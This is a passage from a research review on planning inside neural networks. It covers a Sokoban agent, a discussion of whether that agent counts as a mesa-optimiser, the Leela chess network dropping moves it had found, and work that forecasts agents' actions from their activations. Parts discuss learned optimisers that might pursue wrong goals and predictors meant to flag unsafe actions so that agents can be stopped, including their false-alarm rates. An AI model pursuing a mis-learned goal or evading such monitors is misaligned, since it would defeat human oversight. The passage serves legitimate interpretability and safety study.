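Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that edits with the probes were less effective because the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with future moves, as well as to path channels. They call what probes find "a predictive, not causal representation".

This is too strong for the boxes' routes. Editing the network with the probes worked 82.5% of the time (±2.5 points), so the probes do capture something causal. Editing the channels worked only slightly more often, at 86.3% (±2.1 points), and the two ranges overlap. The figures also come from different experiments. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested the probes on hard levels, while the later paper generally used medium ones, where the agent may be easier to divert.

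The agent's route is a better example, because the gap there is too large to be sampling error. Correlated channels may well explain it, but so might the probes' use of both the outputs h and the memory c. Since c has little influence on play, part of each edit may have had little effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the probe edits with the weights for c set to zero, then with the weights for channels outside the path groups set to zero as well.

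Even so, reading the channels directly gave the better edits for both kinds of route. This was possible here because single channels had recognisable meanings and researchers had already learned from probes what to look for.

### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser

The term "mesa-optimiser" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is an optimiser in this sense. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser. Its own objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the one used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a network could competently pursue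 the wrong goal in situations unlike its training.

On this definition, a system that performs well is an optimiser only if it also searches. A bottle cap does not search for anything, even though an observer could describe keeping water in the bottle as its goal. The FAR.AI post had already presented the DRC agent as a mesa-optimiser in 2024, when the evidence was mostly behavioural. A reader cited Hubinger and colleagues' search condition and asked whether the agent used its extra time to search, or just to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would.

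The later work answers much of that question. During the extra ticks, the network lengthens routes, removes blocked ones and resolves conflicts between competing routes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say their paper answers "in the affirmative" whether mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. They treat the planning process as the search and the strengths of the path channels as a learned value function, an estimate of how good each move is. Targets add positive values to a route, walls add negative ones, and the network chooses the stronger route.

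Spreading positive and negative values would not be enough to meet the search condition. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a researcher at FAR.AI describes the small 2023 study that led to the Sokoban work. The study used Bansal and colleagues' maze solver, which fills dead ends by spreading negative values from them and positive values from the start and the goal. The researcher calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems. The maze solver never has two workable routes to choose between, whereas the Sokoban network holds rival routes and selects one, which meets the search condition in a limited way. It selects square by square, and no part of the known mechanism compares complete plans for all four boxes.

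The objective is harder to find. A route succeeds if it connects a box to a target without hitting a wall, and this criterion is built into how routes start, grow and disappear. The network does not appear to compute a score for each plan and look for the highest. In a conference talk on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues called the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" and, on the same slide, said they could identify "sort of a value function". The second phrase is more accurate. The network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer only if a set of rules for strengthening and weakening routes counts as an explicitly represented objective.

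Training deducted 0.1 points per step, so a value that matched the training reward would be lower for longer routes, but the strengths in the path channels do not depend on length. The agent still prefers short routes because the kernels extend every route at a similar speed, so the shorter one usually connects first. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used this timing effect to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Whether the agent's goal ignores the step penalty therefore depends on whether timing counts as part of the goal.

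The network also has a separate output that estimates future reward and does reflect the penalty for each step, but the agent does not use this estimate when it chooses a move. The paper describes the mismatch as benign, and in ordinary levels the agent pursues what its training rewarded, which is putting boxes on targets. The network is useful for studying how a learned planner works, but it has not yet provided an example of a planner with a seriously wrong goal. Even a clear case of search might not show what goal a system has, since Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

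### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe them in one place as not very useful and in another as sometimes important, particularly on harder levels. In their regression, adding future moves to the present state of the board raised the correlation for the unlabelled channels from 16% to 40%, which suggests that these channels have something to do with the plan. The notes on individual channels include entries such as faint horizontal moves and boxes that may be going left.

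Removing stored information from the 37 non-path channels, which include these 21, had little effect, so they can't hold much of the long-term plan. They could still contribute substantially within a single step. The researchers are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, because some of these path channels predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. But a channel can predict an action almost perfectly even if other channels also affect that action directly. A more direct test would be to change the unlabelled channels while holding the path channels fixed.

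Some of the agent's behaviour also has no explanation yet. The agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels contain both routes, but nobody has found what makes the agent switch. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, as long as the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Small changes that should not matter, like moving the agent by one square or altering the shape of an obstacle, can make it choose a different route that is no better.

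The network considers each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan. Unlike a conventional search program, it has no single representation of the whole board after a series of moves. This may be why the agent can get stuck pushing two boxes on and off the same target indefinitely, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues saw. Each box's route is fine by itself, and the winner-takes-all mechanism only resolves conflicts between directions at one square.

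These details come from one architecture playing one game. A transformer or a network without recurrence might learn a different method. Tracing the weights by hand took the researchers a great deal of work, and in their talk they suggested the Sokoban network as a test for automated interpretability. Du and Chung (2026) tried something similar in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a team of AI agents a trained agent and the research question from Bush and colleagues' study, but not the study's results. The team recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average, but missed that the network plans in both directions.

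## 2025 and 2026: when Leela finds the right move and plays another

Most experiments on look-ahead in Leela used puzzles that the network solves, so they could not show whether Leela sometimes represents a winning line and then plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions where it does. The first version of their paper, from August 2025, was mainly about how Leela's choice of move changes from layer to layer. It treated cases where Leela finds the right move and then drops it as a sign that this change is not smooth. Later versions tested for look-ahead in those positions and explained why Leela drops the right move. The latest version, from November 2026, includes experiments with Leela's search.

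### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens is a method for reading a network's answer from an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for language models in 2020. In most of these models, each layer only adds to a running total, so a researcher can pass the total after any layer straight to the output stage.

Leela's layers also rescale the running total every time they add to it. If h is the list of activations at one square, each layer computes

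h′ = N(α × h + attention update)

new h = N(α × h′ + MLP update)

Here α is a constant of about 2.34. N is a normalisation that subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. Leela's output stage was trained on activations that had passed through all 30 normalisations, so it might not work properly on activations that had skipped some. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the later layers' attention and MLP updates to zero but keep their normalisations, apart from the added constants. Keeping the added constants too changed the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

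Some versions of the lens train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. That would not have worked here, because the translators would learn to remove the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

Leela's 15 layers have numbers from 0 to 14. To see whether the readings made sense as chess, the researchers had the layers play each other, 400 games per pair, always choosing the top move:

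| Move read after | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (normal output) | 2,268 |

The ratings are relative to another Leela network and can't be compared with human ratings. Strength hardly grows between layers 5 and 11, then rises by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. The rise begins around the layer containing L12H12, the attention head Jenner and colleagues studied, which moves information from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's.

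The readings can change a lot from layer to layer. In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn takes it and a rook mates on h6. The early layers favour captures by the queen or a rook. The knight move leads narrowly at layers 6 to 8, then loses first place to a bad queen check. At layer 12, the top choice is the rook move to h6, the right third move played too early. The knight move returns to the top at layer 13 and has a probability of about 88% in the output.

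### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one whose solution is the top move at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The paper's main example is a mate in two. Black can sacrifice the queen by capturing on f1 with check, and then give mate on the next move. These are the probabilities for that capture and for the three moves that overtake it:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
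|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 47.9% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen goes back to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen goes back to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook moves to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

The winning capture is the top move after every layer except the last. Leela plays the queen to c8 instead, after which Stockfish rates Black as behind by the equivalent of almost five pawns.

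Few cases are this dramatic. Across all the forgotten puzzles the researchers collected, the median probability of the correct move is 26% after layer 13 and 16% in the output. In one puzzle, Leela gives a probability of 35.99% to a queen sacrifice that forces mate and 36.12% to a pawn move. The words "found" and "forgot" describe the first example much better than this one.

Sandmann and colleagues built their main dataset with much the same criteria as the original look-ahead study. Leela still had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Forgetting is rarer in ordinary puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, Leela solves 88.6%, forgets about 4.5% (a figure implied by the published results), and never finds the solution to the rest at any layer. Other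 Leela networks, with different sizes and training, forget puzzles too.

The definition allows for luck, because with so many intermediate readings and a top move that keeps changing, the right move will sometimes come first by chance or because it is a tempting capture. In the mate in two, three other queen captures rank just below the correct one at layer 0, which looks more like a general preference for captures than calculation. The lens alone therefore cannot show that Leela worked out a line and then rejected it.

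### Look-ahead in positions that Leela gets wrong

The researchers ran the original study's three tests on the forgotten puzzles. Leela still gives the correct move some probability in these positions, so the researchers could measure how much an intervention lowers that probability.

Activation patching gave the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. The 3rd move's landing square again had an unusually large influence in the middle and late layers. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, patching that square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares.

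The same attention weight in L12H12 was again far more important than the head's other 4,095 weights. Cutting that connection in both L12H12 and L13H3, one of the additional heads that Cruz found, displaced the correct move from first place in 32.2% of the 3,781 forgotten puzzles where it still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting each head's strongest other connection displaced it in 8.4%. At least a substantial minority of these solutions therefore depended on look-ahead. The true share could be higher, because the information may also travel by other routes.

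Probes predicted the 3rd move's landing square correctly up to 79% of the time on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. The probe requires the landing square of the correct 1st move as input. An observer can read that square from Leela's output in a solved puzzle, but the output would usually give the wrong square in a forgotten one.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally in these positions. "Normally" is a little strong, given the lower probe accuracy. But the tests show that Leela usually represents the winning continuation and that this raises the winning move's score, though not enough for Leela to play it.

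### Quiet moves in place of sacrifices

In the main dataset, 87.3% of the solutions that Leela forgets involve a sacrifice, 76.9% begin with a check and 78.0% begin with a capture. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela instead plays a quiet move, which is not a sacrifice, check or capture. The difficulty of the selected puzzles explains some of this, but sacrifices are also more common among forgotten puzzles in the general set, where 57% involve one, compared with 26% of solved puzzles. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles in the main dataset end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

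In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela still solves the puzzle after the last layer's attention step, and the MLP that follows removes the solution. An MLP processes each square separately, so it can only reweigh information that has already reached the square, not bring in something new from elsewhere on the board, such as a defender that refutes the sacrifice.

Leela also estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, its estimated chance of winning is higher after the correct move than after the move it plays. The researchers obtained these estimates by making each move on the board and running the network again. In the puzzle position itself, the average estimate is 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the estimate for a win rises to 75.6%. The higher estimate doesn't contradict Leela's choice of move, because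 the two outputs are for different positions, and most of the evidence that Leela recognizes the win appears only after the correct move has been made.

Leela may have found the win despite its low estimate before the move, because that estimate also reflects the other moves it might play. The weighted average of the estimates after each legal move is 23.0% here, and the correct move contributes 12.8 points of that. The mate in two is harder to explain this way. Leela gives the mating move a probability of 5.8% and rates the position after it as a near-certain win, so the estimate beforehand should be about 6%, but it is 1.4%. The winning line seems to have had very little influence on that estimate.

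### Measuring caution

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the losses to "safety priors", meaning learned preferences for cautious chess (unrelated to AI safety). Sacrifices usually fail, so a general reluctance to give up pieces would help Leela in most games but hurt it in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

To measure caution, they used the evaluation terms that programmers wrote by hand for Stockfish 8. Four of these terms concern safety: the safety of one's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, one's own threats and the opponent's threats. Let c(s) be the value of one term in position s. A move m that leads to position s′ changes it by

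Δc(m) = c(s′) − c(s)

The preference of a layer for that concept is the average change over all legal moves, weighted by the probabilities that the logit lens reads from the layer:

preference = Σ π(m) × Δc(m)

Suppose one move raises the value of a player's threats by 100 points and another leaves it unchanged. A layer that gives the first move 60% and the second 40% has a preference of 60. If a later layer gives them 10% and 90%, the preference falls to 10.

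The researchers computed this for 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Over the last few layers, the preference shifts towards moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Because these are ordinary positions, the late shift towards caution is general and not limited to forgotten puzzles.

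### Steering Leela towards riskier play

If caution causes the losses, reducing it should bring the solutions back. The researchers changed the activations at every square in one layer by

new h = h + a × n × v

where v is a direction of length one, n is the average length of the activation lists in that layer and a is the strength of the push, between −1.5 and 1.5. To find v, they calculated how a small change in each activation would alter the final output's preference for a concept, then averaged this over all 64 squares in 10,000 ordinary game positions. No puzzles went into the calculation.

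The best setting was a = −0.5 at layer 13, for the concept of the opponent's threats. It makes Leela put less weight on reducing those threats. This is a large change, with half the magnitude of a typical activation list. With it, Leela solved 92.4% of the general set instead of 88.6%. Leela also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the main dataset, excluding the few that also appeared in the general set.

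Leela gained a little over 500 puzzles in the general set but lost 129 that it had solved before. That is only about 1.5% of its earlier successes, but puzzles favor riskier play because nearly every one has a winning move, often a forcing one. In ordinary games, the same push might well lead Leela to give away pieces for nothing.

The steering results alone do not establish a safety prior. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes Leela play more such moves should recover some of them. Steering also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that Leela had never solved at any layer. These puzzles had no intermediate solution to restore, so part of the benefit must come from a general bias towards the kind of move that solves puzzles.

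Sandmann and colleagues tested this alternative. For 31 Stockfish concepts, they measured how well each one separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates in a position. Concepts that separated them better also tended to be better for steering, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts, and the fourth, the safety of Leela's own king, worked only slightly better. They also chose the best concept, layer and strength on one random half of the general set and tested the choice on the other half. In all 200 repetitions, the best concept was one of the four safety concepts, and random directions did much worse.

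Steering an early layer also suggests that the late layers are responsible. Steering layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The steering therefore mostly prevented the late loss and did little to strengthen the solution before then.

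These results are good evidence that a late shift towards cautious moves makes Leela fail many of these puzzles. They are weaker evidence that the network represents "safety". The steering direction is defined as whatever changes the output's average score on a term that programmers wrote for Stockfish, a different program. Leela might instead have learned separate rules, such as not giving up the queen or exposing a rook, and steering could weaken them all at once. The researchers acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements the preference, and they ran their steering and look-ahead tests on only one network. A useful further test would use positions where a tempting sacrifice fails and a quiet move wins. If caution is the cause, the same steering should make Leela choose the sacrifice.

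### The training target and the average position

Leela was trained to match a tree search, so it might have dropped these moves because the search also avoided the sacrifices. To check, the researchers ran the search on every puzzle with the settings that had produced Leela's training data. A typical search made about 860 visits to positions.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
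| Correct move in the training target (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Correct move after layer 13 (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Correct move in the output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Training loss after layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Training loss in the output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The target puts almost all of its weight on the correct move in both groups. If these forgotten puzzles had come up in training, the target would have pushed Leela towards the solution. Sandmann and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the network rather than to its training objective.

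That is right about the target for each position, but training minimises the average loss over many positions, and the table suggests how this could produce a layer that is sometimes harmful. The last layer raises the loss by 0.5 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by 0.5 on solved ones. There are almost three times as many solved puzzles, so the average loss over both groups falls from 1.21 to 0.98. The last layer also adds about 600 rating points in the tournament. A network with limited capacity could therefore reach a low average loss by learning a cautious rule that is wrong in some positions. A larger network might learn the exceptions too.

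Leela normally plays with search, which corrects most of these mistakes. The engine finds 53.7% of the forgotten solutions when it can search up to 8 positions, 78.3% with 32 and 97.8% with 800. Search helps because it tries the sacrifice and evaluates the resulting positions, which the network usually judges accurately. Sandmann and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that language models trained on sampled chains of reasoning lack this correction, because a model that rarely samples the right approach is rarely rewarded for it.

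### A correct reading and a wrong forecast

In every forgotten puzzle, Leela's middle layers contain the winning line but Leela plays a different move, so predicting its move from that line fails even when the line has been read accurately. Interfering with the line lowers the score of its first move, so the line does affect the choice, but it is only one of several influences and the others outweigh it. By contrast, a program that had calculated a forced mate would play it, however it generally rated queen sacrifices.

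Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan requires prediction as well as influence. The forgotten lines show that a represented line can influence the output and still be a wrong prediction.

Taking the type of move into account could improve the forecast. The figures for the general set imply that when Leela ranks the solution first at some layer, it ends up ranking another move first about 10% of the time if the solution involves a sacrifice and about 3% otherwise. The forecast also depends on which system is being predicted. For the network alone, the quiet move is the better guess in a forgotten puzzle, but for the full engine with a budget of 800 positions, the line in the middle layers is almost always right.

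## 2024 to 2026: forecasting actions from internal plans

A decoded plan helps a forecaster only if it adds to what they could find out more easily. They can usually see the agent's surroundings, and with a copy of the agent and a simulator, they can run the agent ahead of time. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared these options in Sokoban. It illustrates why forecasts matter with a self-driving car about to run a red light, where a warning would leave time to intervene. Chung and Krueger later worked with Bush on the study that decoded the DRC agent's plans.

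### Four agents and their next five actions

Chung and colleagues distinguish three types of agent. Explicit planners choose actions by trying them out in a simulator or a learned world model. Implicit planners have no such model but behave as if they plan, and non-planning agents show no sign of planning. The researchers trained four agents for 25 million steps each, then built predictors that used some of each agent's internal information:

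| Agent | Type | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, with a hand-written tree search | Explicit planner | The line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker, which learns how to use its world model | Explicit planner | Every line it simulated and a summary of the search tree |
| DRC(3,3) | Implicit planner | The recurrent layers' activations at every tick |
| IMPALA, a convolutional network without memory | Non-planning | The activations of the last convolutional layer |

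Each predictor was a neural network that also received the picture of the level and the agent's current action. It learned from up to 50,000 recorded steps of play, and the researchers tested it on another 10,000. Its task was to estimate

P(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅ | s, a₀)

where s is the current position, a₀ is the current action and a₁ to a₅ are the next five. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. The agents always took their top-rated action, so their choices involved no chance.

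The predictor got all five of MuZero's next actions right 40% of the time when given only the position and the current action, and 87% of the time when it also had MuZero's plan. If mistakes at different steps were independent, these scores would correspond to about 83% and 97% per action. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain. MuZero searches again before every action and can abandon its earlier plan, but it evidently doesn't do so often within five steps.

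The activations of the DRC and IMPALA agents improved the forecasts only moderately. The gain for DRC is not evidence of a plan, because the activations of IMPALA, the non-planning agent, helped too. Chung and colleagues point out that the activations may just be easier to learn from than the raw image.

This result probably understates what an observer could learn from a DRC agent. MuZero's plan is already a list of actions, whereas the predictor had to learn how the DRC agent's activations correspond to routes on the board. Bush and colleagues later made this correspondence much easier to learn by giving their probes a separate label for each square. The agent was also early in its training. Bush and colleagues trained theirs ten times as long, and in the replication by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, the benefit of thinking steps was still growing after 25 million steps of training.

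Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The colour had no effect on the game. Plans from MuZero and Thinker made these forecasts much better, but activations from the DRC and IMPALA agents did not help. The researchers suggest that the DRC and IMPALA agents ignore the blue square because it does not affect their reward, whereas the world models of MuZero and Thinker had learned to reproduce the whole picture, including the blue square. This can't be the full explanation, because every predictor received the picture with the blue square as input and needed only the agent's route. But it does point to a limit on reading activations, since an agent may not represent something that matters to the observer but does not affect its reward.

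### Simulating the agent, and what a poor world model does

Chung and colleagues also trained a world model alongside each DRC and IMPALA agent, let the agent play five steps inside it and gave the simulated steps to the predictor. These forecasts were even better than those based on the explicit planners' plans, because the world model was an almost perfect copy of the game.

In Sokoban, an observer could do better still by running the agent in a copy of the actual game, which would give every future action exactly. Chung and colleagues left this option out because most real settings have no perfect simulator. They then made the world model worse in three ways:

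- They reduced the number of channels in its main block from 128 to 32. In one example, the smaller model showed the agent pushing a box through a wall, and the blue square disappeared.
- They changed the game so that the agent's action had no effect 25% of the time. The world model could predict only one outcome, and the agent gradually faded from its pictures.
- They displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position. The agent then vanished from the predicted pictures completely.

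Action forecasts based on the explicit planners' plans generally lost less accuracy than those made by simulating the other two agents. Chung and colleagues explain that a tree search can work with bad pictures as long as it predicts rewards and values well. But an agent in a faulty simulation receives pictures unlike any in its training and may act as it never would in the real game. For event forecasts, neither method was consistently more robust.

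This comparison changes both the agent and the method, so it is weak evidence that plans are more robust than simulations in general. The researchers also trained only one agent of each kind for these tests, compared with three in the main experiment. A cleaner test would use the same DRC agent for both methods. Reading its activations does not require a world model, so shrinking the world model could not make that forecast worse. Readable plans would be most valuable for agents like this when nobody can build a good simulator.

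Chung and colleagues also warn that false alarms could lead someone to shut down an agent that was about to behave safely. Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe, and a predictor detects 90% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 actions, it would detect 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. A predictor with high overall accuracy could therefore still be hard to use for stopping an agent automatically.

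### What 90% at 50 steps means

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report the most impressive forecasting figure for a network without a built-in planner. Their probe for box directions predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. But the probe predicts which way a box will move from a given square, not the agent's next 50 actions.

If each step of a forecast were right 90% of the time and mistakes were independent, all ten steps of a sequence would be right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Getting all ten right 90% of the time would require almost 99% accuracy at each step. Mistakes in Sokoban probably cluster, because one wrong turn usually makes the rest of a route wrong too. Complete ten-step forecasts would then be right more than 35% of the time, but accuracy on single squares is not enough to calculate how much more.

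The 90% figure also covers only moves that happened, so an arrow for a move that never happens lowers the probe's F1 score of 86.4% but not the 90%. Both figures exclude the first five steps of each level, when a hasty push can do the most damage.

An observer also needs to know the order in which the agent will push the boxes and the path it will walk between them. Even if the agent finished each box before starting the next, it could push four boxes in 24 orders. The separate probes for the next box and the agent's directions could provide this information, but they are less accurate, and a forecast that combined all three probes would include errors from each.

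How well a probe can forecast moves also depends on the network. The same kind of probe predicted 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead in the group's ResNet. In the smaller DRC(1,1), the probe's F1 score was about 60%, compared with 84% for the DRC(3,3). The weaker planner's moves are harder to forecast from its plan, although its mistakes may be the ones an observer most wants to predict.

Even a correctly decoded plan can go out of date. In one level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps to the right, returned to where it had started and went left, so a forecast based on the first path would have failed after three steps. The plan also changes when the network prunes blocked routes, a process that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced. A forecaster therefore has to decode the plan again after every step and should rely mainly on the next few actions in it. This could still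 be useful in Sokoban, where a warning one step before an irreversible push would be enough to prevent it.

### What 92% means in chess

The probe's 92% accuracy on Leela is even further from a forecast, because Jenner and colleagues measured it only on puzzles that Leela solves and where the reply is nearly forced. In most positions, a forecaster would not know which reply to expect, or whether Leela would play the solution or drop it, as it does in the forgotten puzzles.

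An observer could check part of this filter by playing the expected moves on the board and running Leela on each new position. But Leela's output in the later position would already give its third move, so the observer wouldn't need a probe. As in Sokoban, the exact rules that let researchers check a decoded plan also give them an easier way to forecast moves.

### Where a foraging agent will be

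*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* studied forecasts in ForageWorld, a much less orderly game. The agent lives in an arena of 96×96 squares but sees only the 9×11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when tired and avoid predators. It is a 512-unit recurrent network with no world model, and it learns from reward.

The researchers trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions from its current activations. They trained the decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, which is a long time in this game because a trained agent eats about once every 95 steps.

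Such a decoder predicts the agent's future location but not its route. The baseline was also easy to beat because it used only the average distance the agent moves. In a bounded arena, an agent near the eastern edge will probably be further west later, whether or not it has planned to go there. These agents also tend to return to their starting point. A stricter test would compare the decoder with one that receives only the agent's current position.

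How well the decoders could read positions also depended on the agent's training. Besides learning from reward, the agent had to output its own position relative to where it started. When the researchers removed this extra task, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agent did worse in large arenas. Someone who can influence training may therefore be able to make an agent easier to forecast, at least in this respect, and also improve its performance.

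Some of the agent's choices can be predicted from its history alone. The researchers examined its choice of which food patch to revisit, measured 50 steps before it ate there. It tended to choose patches that it had visited recently, where it had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. These preferences can be used to predict a likely destination without the agent's activations, so they are another baseline that a decoded plan would have to beat.

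### Rhymes and blocks in language models

Language models have no board that researchers can use to find where a plan might be stored. In the games, researchers can also check every forecast against a definite answer, and the set of possible actions is small and fixed. Tests on language models have sometimes had these two advantages.

In the best-known example of look-ahead in a language model, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing poetry, selects a rhyming word before it writes the line that will end with it. A forecast of that word is easy to check, since it appears a few words later, but the model can choose from its whole vocabulary. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from tracing single passes through a closed model, whose activations outside researchers cannot inspect. The forecast also covers only the rhyming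 word, not the words before it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for planned rhymes with linear probes at the line break. Some future words are easy to predict without any plan, so as a control it trains similar probes on ordinary text and compares them with guesses based only on how common each token is. In ordinary reasoning, models seem to hold much less information about what comes later. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict up to eight tokens ahead and found that accuracy fell with distance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) got inconclusive results at longer distances, even with non-linear probes.

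*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies block-stacking, a task closer to the games. The model receives a starting arrangement of coloured blocks and a target arrangement, and fills in the missing block in each step of a plan. After training on the task, two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, completed 61% and 63% of the hardest six-step plans. The researchers trained probes to read the colours needed at later steps. The middle and upper layers contained some information about the next few choices, but the probes were less accurate for more distant ones.

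The researchers used 400 plans, all of which the model had completed correctly, so the probes have the same limitation as the one on Leela. They kept only 80 of these plans for testing. Each test puzzle had only one shortest plan, so a simple program could have predicted the model's correct choices from the starting and target arrangements.

### Language models as agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues report the closest language-model counterpart to Chung and colleagues' experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They placed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in text grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares, where it had to reach a goal. They then trained decoders on 3,000 runs to predict ten actions from the model's activations. The decoders predicted all ten at once, since a decoder that predicted one action at a time could have used its early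 guesses to make up plausible later ones.

The best decoder predicted the next action correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned about its move, and 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before. For five actions in a row, the best result was 7.3%, from activations recorded before the reasoning. Random guesses would be right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain information about later actions. But 7.3% is far below the 40% that Chung and colleagues' predictor achieved for MuZero from the board alone. The model's choices also included some randomness, which limits how accurate any forecast can be.

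A better comparison would be a program that finds the shortest path. In Arghal and colleagues' behavioural tests, the model's actions were optimal about 87% of the time, averaged over grid sizes. In mazes without loops, which have only one best move at each step, the model took that move 67% of the time. A shortest-path program would therefore predict the next action correctly in these mazes about as often as the decoder did across all grids. It would probably do better in most other grids, except where several moves were equally good.

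The researchers also decoded the model's internal map of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were bad in the real grid were optimal in the decoded map, so the map could help predict mistakes. But some mistakes will look optimal in an imprecise map by chance. Overall, the model's moves were optimal less often in the decoded map (82.5%) than in the real grid, so the map might be most useful alongside the real grid.

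Every square in these grids was a single token, so the text provided a kind of board. But the decoders read activations at the end of the prompt or the end of the reasoning, rather than at the tokens for the squares. Activation patching changed the model's actions only when the researchers patched all layers at once, either at the tokens for the squares or just before the action.

### Decisions that change during reasoning

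In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how GPT-OSS-20B's choice of action changed as it reasoned about moving through a 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action immediately. On average, the model gave the action it would eventually take a probability of 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92% in the final quarter.

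The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In decisions where the text also stated a clear choice, the preference almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. Forcing an early answer can therefore reveal the model's choice before the text states it. This method requires no probe, but it predicts only one action. The model received no record of earlier steps, so it had to work out any plan again at each step.

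Okcu and colleagues also transplanted written reasoning from one decision into another, and the model's forced action followed the transplanted text. Editing the activations had much less effect. For a model that reasons in writing, the text may be a better place than the activations to look for a usable plan.

Some of a model's decisions may be predictable from its internal activations before it starts reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether models would call an external tool, such as a search function. In two models and two sets of tasks, linear probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 90%, where guessing would give 50%. Steering along a related direction changed the decision in 79% of cases in the most favourable setting.

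This is a single yes-or-no decision, and the prompt may reveal much of the answer, since some prompts list no tools. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene, and compared probes of its activations with predictions from the text alone. When the model answered without reasoning, the probe's AUC was 99.7%, against 62.1% for the text. When the model reasoned first, probes of its activations before the reasoning predicted the decision little better than the text did. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they may both be right, but a high probe score before reasoning needs to be compared with a prediction from the text alone.

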